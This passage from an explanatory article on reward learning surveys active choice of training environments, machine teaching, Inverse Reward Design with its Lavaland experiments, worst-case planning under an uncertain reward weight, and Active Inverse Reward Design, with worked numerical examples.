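| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and probably with the swimmer, whose score of 69 has a standard error of 12. For the other two robots, variety accounted for the whole improvement. Some changes of environment hardly matter, since a policy that only copied the expert's actions scored 130 with the swimmer.

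### Twenty demonstrations instead of a hundred

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much information each adds about the weights. They measure information by how sensitive the expert's behaviour is to a small change in the reward. When actions have predictable results, this measure is proportional to the variance of the feature counts, as in the earlier derivation, so a choice with an obvious answer adds almost no information.

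For each direction, the learner divides the information an environment would add by the information it already has, and it picks the environment with the largest relative gain. Suppose it has 100 units of information about the combined weight of laptop and papers, but only 1 unit about the difference between them. A room that adds a quarter of a unit about the combined weight scores 0.0025, while a room that adds the same amount about the difference scores 0.25, a hundred times as much.

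The calculation relies on the current reward estimate, which may be poor at first. The full method therefore starts by rotating through the environments, then switches to choosing them actively. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. Rotation alone has no such guarantee, because it keeps returning to environments where further demonstrations add no new information.

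The experiments used sets of 100 mazes with 49 cells each, in which a simulated expert earned reward by waiting at any of three goals. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60, so the warm-up, which the proof requires, hurt performance in practice. Choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations worked less well than rotation.

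The active rule often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A learner can use these unsolvable mazes to find out where there is no reward, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed them as uninformative. The expert in this model has a slight preference for varied actions, so it wanders evenly when every cell it can reach is equally good. If one of those cells carried a reward, the expert would wait there. Wandering evenly therefore shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. But in a solvable maze, the expert passes through ordinary cells on the way to a goal, and the learner may wrongly credit some of the reward to them. An unsolvable maze has to be fairly open to be useful, because a walled-in expert can reach only a few cells.

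A real person in a maze with no way out might stand still and ask for help instead of wandering evenly, and the model would treat this as a preference for that cell. These experiments used only simulated experts, and the learner knew exactly how random their choices were.

The benefit of active choice also depends on which environments are available. Villin and colleagues built sets of ten environments, collected 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. Losses are multiplied by 100 here.

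| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Actively, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Actively, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| By the earlier rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| In rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly varied set, nearly all the improvement came from using more than one environment. Actively choosing environments mattered more when some were redundant and others were unusual.

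The loss in an unseen environment also has a part that more demonstrations can't reduce. It comes from reward differences that matter there but that none of the available environments can reveal.

### A teacher who already knows the answer

The machine teaching paper by Larian and colleagues approaches the problem from the teacher's side. The teacher knows the true weights and looks for the smallest set of examples that will convey them. It first lists every constraint of the form "this path scores at least as high as that one" that feedback could establish in the training environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered. Finally, it selects individual pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

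Larian and colleagues generated 50 small grids with different layouts and held out ten for testing. Rewards taught by this method led to no loss in the held-out layouts of one type of grid, for any of four kinds of feedback, and to almost none in the other type, which contained lava. The same amount of feedback, drawn at random across environments, left clear losses. The chosen feedback covered every constraint on the list, and the random feedback only a small fraction. Both used a similar number of environments, averaging 4.3 against 5.2 for demonstrations in the first type of grid, so the choice of environments and examples mattered more than the number of environments.

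Since the teacher knows the answer, this result shows how much well-chosen examples can achieve, but not how a learner could find them. The held-out grids also only rearranged familiar features, without adding new ones.

A single demonstration provides a lot of information because it shows that the best path beats its alternatives. With only five examples of each kind of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most. But they never show which of two bad paths is worse, which matters for options people normally avoid. Comparisons can show this, and with unlimited feedback they left the least ambiguity. Random comparisons can still provide little information. In the lava grids they did worse than emergency stops, because a person usually stops the robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

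### Extreme cases

A demonstration can show which of two bad options is worse if circumstances rule out the good one. In the second *Goal completion* post, Armstrong proposes urgent medical flights that would let the learner tell whether accelerations of size 2 or size 3 are worse. Suppose that each turn of delay on an urgent flight carries a penalty of 100 instead of 1. The table gives the total penalties for the three plans described earlier, under the true reward and under the rival reward that swaps the penalties for the two sizes of acceleration.

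| Plan | Size 2 costs 10, size 3 costs 1,000 | Size 2 costs 1,000, size 3 costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 turns, size 1 only | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 9 turns, eight accelerations of size 2 | 980 | 8,900 |
| 7 turns, six accelerations of size 3 | 6,700 | 760 |

The best plan uses size 2 under the true reward and size 3 under the rival, so one flight by a perfect pilot is enough to tell the two rewards apart. This works only if the delay penalty is in the right range. With a penalty of 10, the slow plan is the best of the three under both rewards.

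The learner also needs information that the flight is urgent. If it applies the usual delay penalty of 1 per turn, it will infer that saving three turns was worth eight uncomfortable accelerations, so each acceleration has a penalty of at most three eighths. It would then fly ordinary passengers uncomfortably fast.

Some extreme cases are too dangerous or too rare to record. Armstrong suggests that people can sometimes supply the missing trade-off directly. Actuaries, for example, may already have worked out how to weigh discomfort and injury against death.

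### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes a designer writes a reward function by hand and tests it in a few situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The paper assumes that designers are more likely to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

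Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w the weights the designer truly cares about. Let μ(v) be the expected feature counts of a robot that follows v in the training environment. The probability of writing v is then

P(v | w) = exp(β w · μ(v)) / Z(w)

where β expresses how good the designer is at the job, and Z(w) sums exp(β w · μ(u)) over every reward u that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

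P(w | v) ∝ [exp(β w · μ(v)) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Now suppose the training environment has no lava. The lava count in μ(u) is zero for every reward u, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The fraction depends only on the other weights. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of them, then

P(w_lava | v) = P(w_lava)

The posterior over lava's reward weight equals the prior, whatever weight the designer wrote. A written weight of zero means only that the designer never had to think about lava.

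Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either with a sample of rewards or with the normaliser from maximum-entropy IRL. The second approximation treats the written reward as β demonstrations with feature counts μ(v), so the method misses whatever learning from those demonstrations would miss.

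### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that a weight is uncertain doesn't change what a robot does if it plans with the weight's average value. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the robot can either cross one cell of lava or take a detour that reduces its reward by 0.3. A planner that uses the average weight scores crossing at 0 and the detour at −0.3, so it drives into the lava. A worst-case planner scores crossing at −1, so it takes the detour, and it would take any detour that reduced the reward by less than 1.

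This planner maximises the lowest possible reward. The worst-case methods that Lazzati and Metelli discuss instead minimise the largest possible loss compared with the best choice, and here that means crossing rather than taking the detour. Crossing can lose at most 0.7, if the weight is −1, while the detour can lose 1.3, if the weight is +1 and the robot has missed something valuable. An engineer who asks for "worst-case planning" needs to specify whether the planner should maximise the lowest reward or minimise the largest loss.

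The worst case also depends on the prior. If the lava weight lay between −0.2 and 0.2, even the cautious planner would cross the lava. A Gaussian prior has no lower limit, so the worst case depends on how many weights the planner samples. With variance 1, the lowest of ten samples averages about −1.5, and the lowest of a thousand about −3.2. A robot with a computer fast enough to draw a thousand samples instead of ten would therefore accept a detour about twice as long.

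Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use sampled weights, and they tried two ways of finding the worst case. One applies a single worst sample to the whole path, so that sample has to be bad for every kind of terrain at once. The other takes the worst sample separately at each step, which is more cautious and worked much better with approximate samples.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps they call Lavaland. The robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

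In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. A robot that followed the reward exactly as written drove through lava in its way, while one that combined the posterior with worst-case planning reliably avoided it.

A second version had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. As with the laptop and the papers, the training map determined only the combined weight of the two sensors' target signals. Whichever signal the literal robot's written reward favoured could lead it to lava cells. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

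The remaining versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the written reward was a linear function of these raw numbers, the cautious robot did about as well as in the simpler versions. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

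The designers in these experiments were simulated too, and the model assumes that their mistakes are random. A real designer may make the same mistake every time. The method also can't help if none of its candidate rewards is close to the true one, for example if terrain appears only as a colour code and no linear function of that code gives the right rewards.

### Worse than what?

Worst-case planning has a technical weakness that average planning lacks. Adding a constant to a feature can change which path has the best worst case, even though it changes the reward of every path by the same amount and so never affects which path has the best average.

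In the lava example, crossing has a lava count of 1 and the detour has a count of 0. If the engineer subtracts 1 from both counts, crossing scores 0 whatever the value of w. The detour scores −w − 0.3, which is −1.3 in the worst case, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. The subtraction has moved only the zero point, since the difference between the two routes' scores is still w + 0.3 for every possible weight.

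The planner therefore needs a reference to compare each path with, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the reference is the starting state, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average feature count from training, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The third option scores each path relative to all the others available under the same weights. The training average worked best in Lavaland, where the robot could usually find a path similar to ones it had taken before. It might work less well where every path involves something new, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

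### Lava or gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection that a worst-case robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. If the unfamiliar cell has a weight between −1 and 1, it is as likely to be gold as lava. The worst-case planner loses 0.3 in reward by taking the detour in both cases, and never observes which it was.

They suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. If the robot could learn the true weight first, it would cross whenever the weight was above −0.3 and take the detour otherwise. Its average reward would be about 0.12, compared with 0 for always crossing and −0.3 for always taking the detour. Asking is therefore worthwhile for a robot that would otherwise cross if it reduces the reward by less than 0.12, and for one that would otherwise take the detour if it reduces the reward by less than 0.42.

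Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). In their example, Alice writes a reward for a program that books flights but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The program still picks the best flight in her test set, a $7 nonstop, so she doesn't notice the omission. The method then asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the second. If the flights are otherwise alike, the learner can infer that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. Like the urgent rocket flights, the question makes her choose between options she would normally reject.

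The learner picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. This favours questions that Alice could answer without hesitation but whose answers the learner can't predict. In simulations with 20 features, asking about small sets of randomly chosen reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Actively chosen questions did better still and often identified the true reward.

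Comparing two whole reward functions can be hard if they differ in many ways, so Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer adjust the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on their method but uses only the comparisons, because of performance problems with the weight adjustments.

Neither kind of question solves the original lava problem if the designer judges each reward by the behaviour it produces in the training environment, because the lava weight makes no difference there. The question has to come with a new environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2021 method by He and Dragan that searches for unusual environments in which the written reward fails, so that the designer can revise it. Such a search can find a map with lava only if the simulator can produce one.
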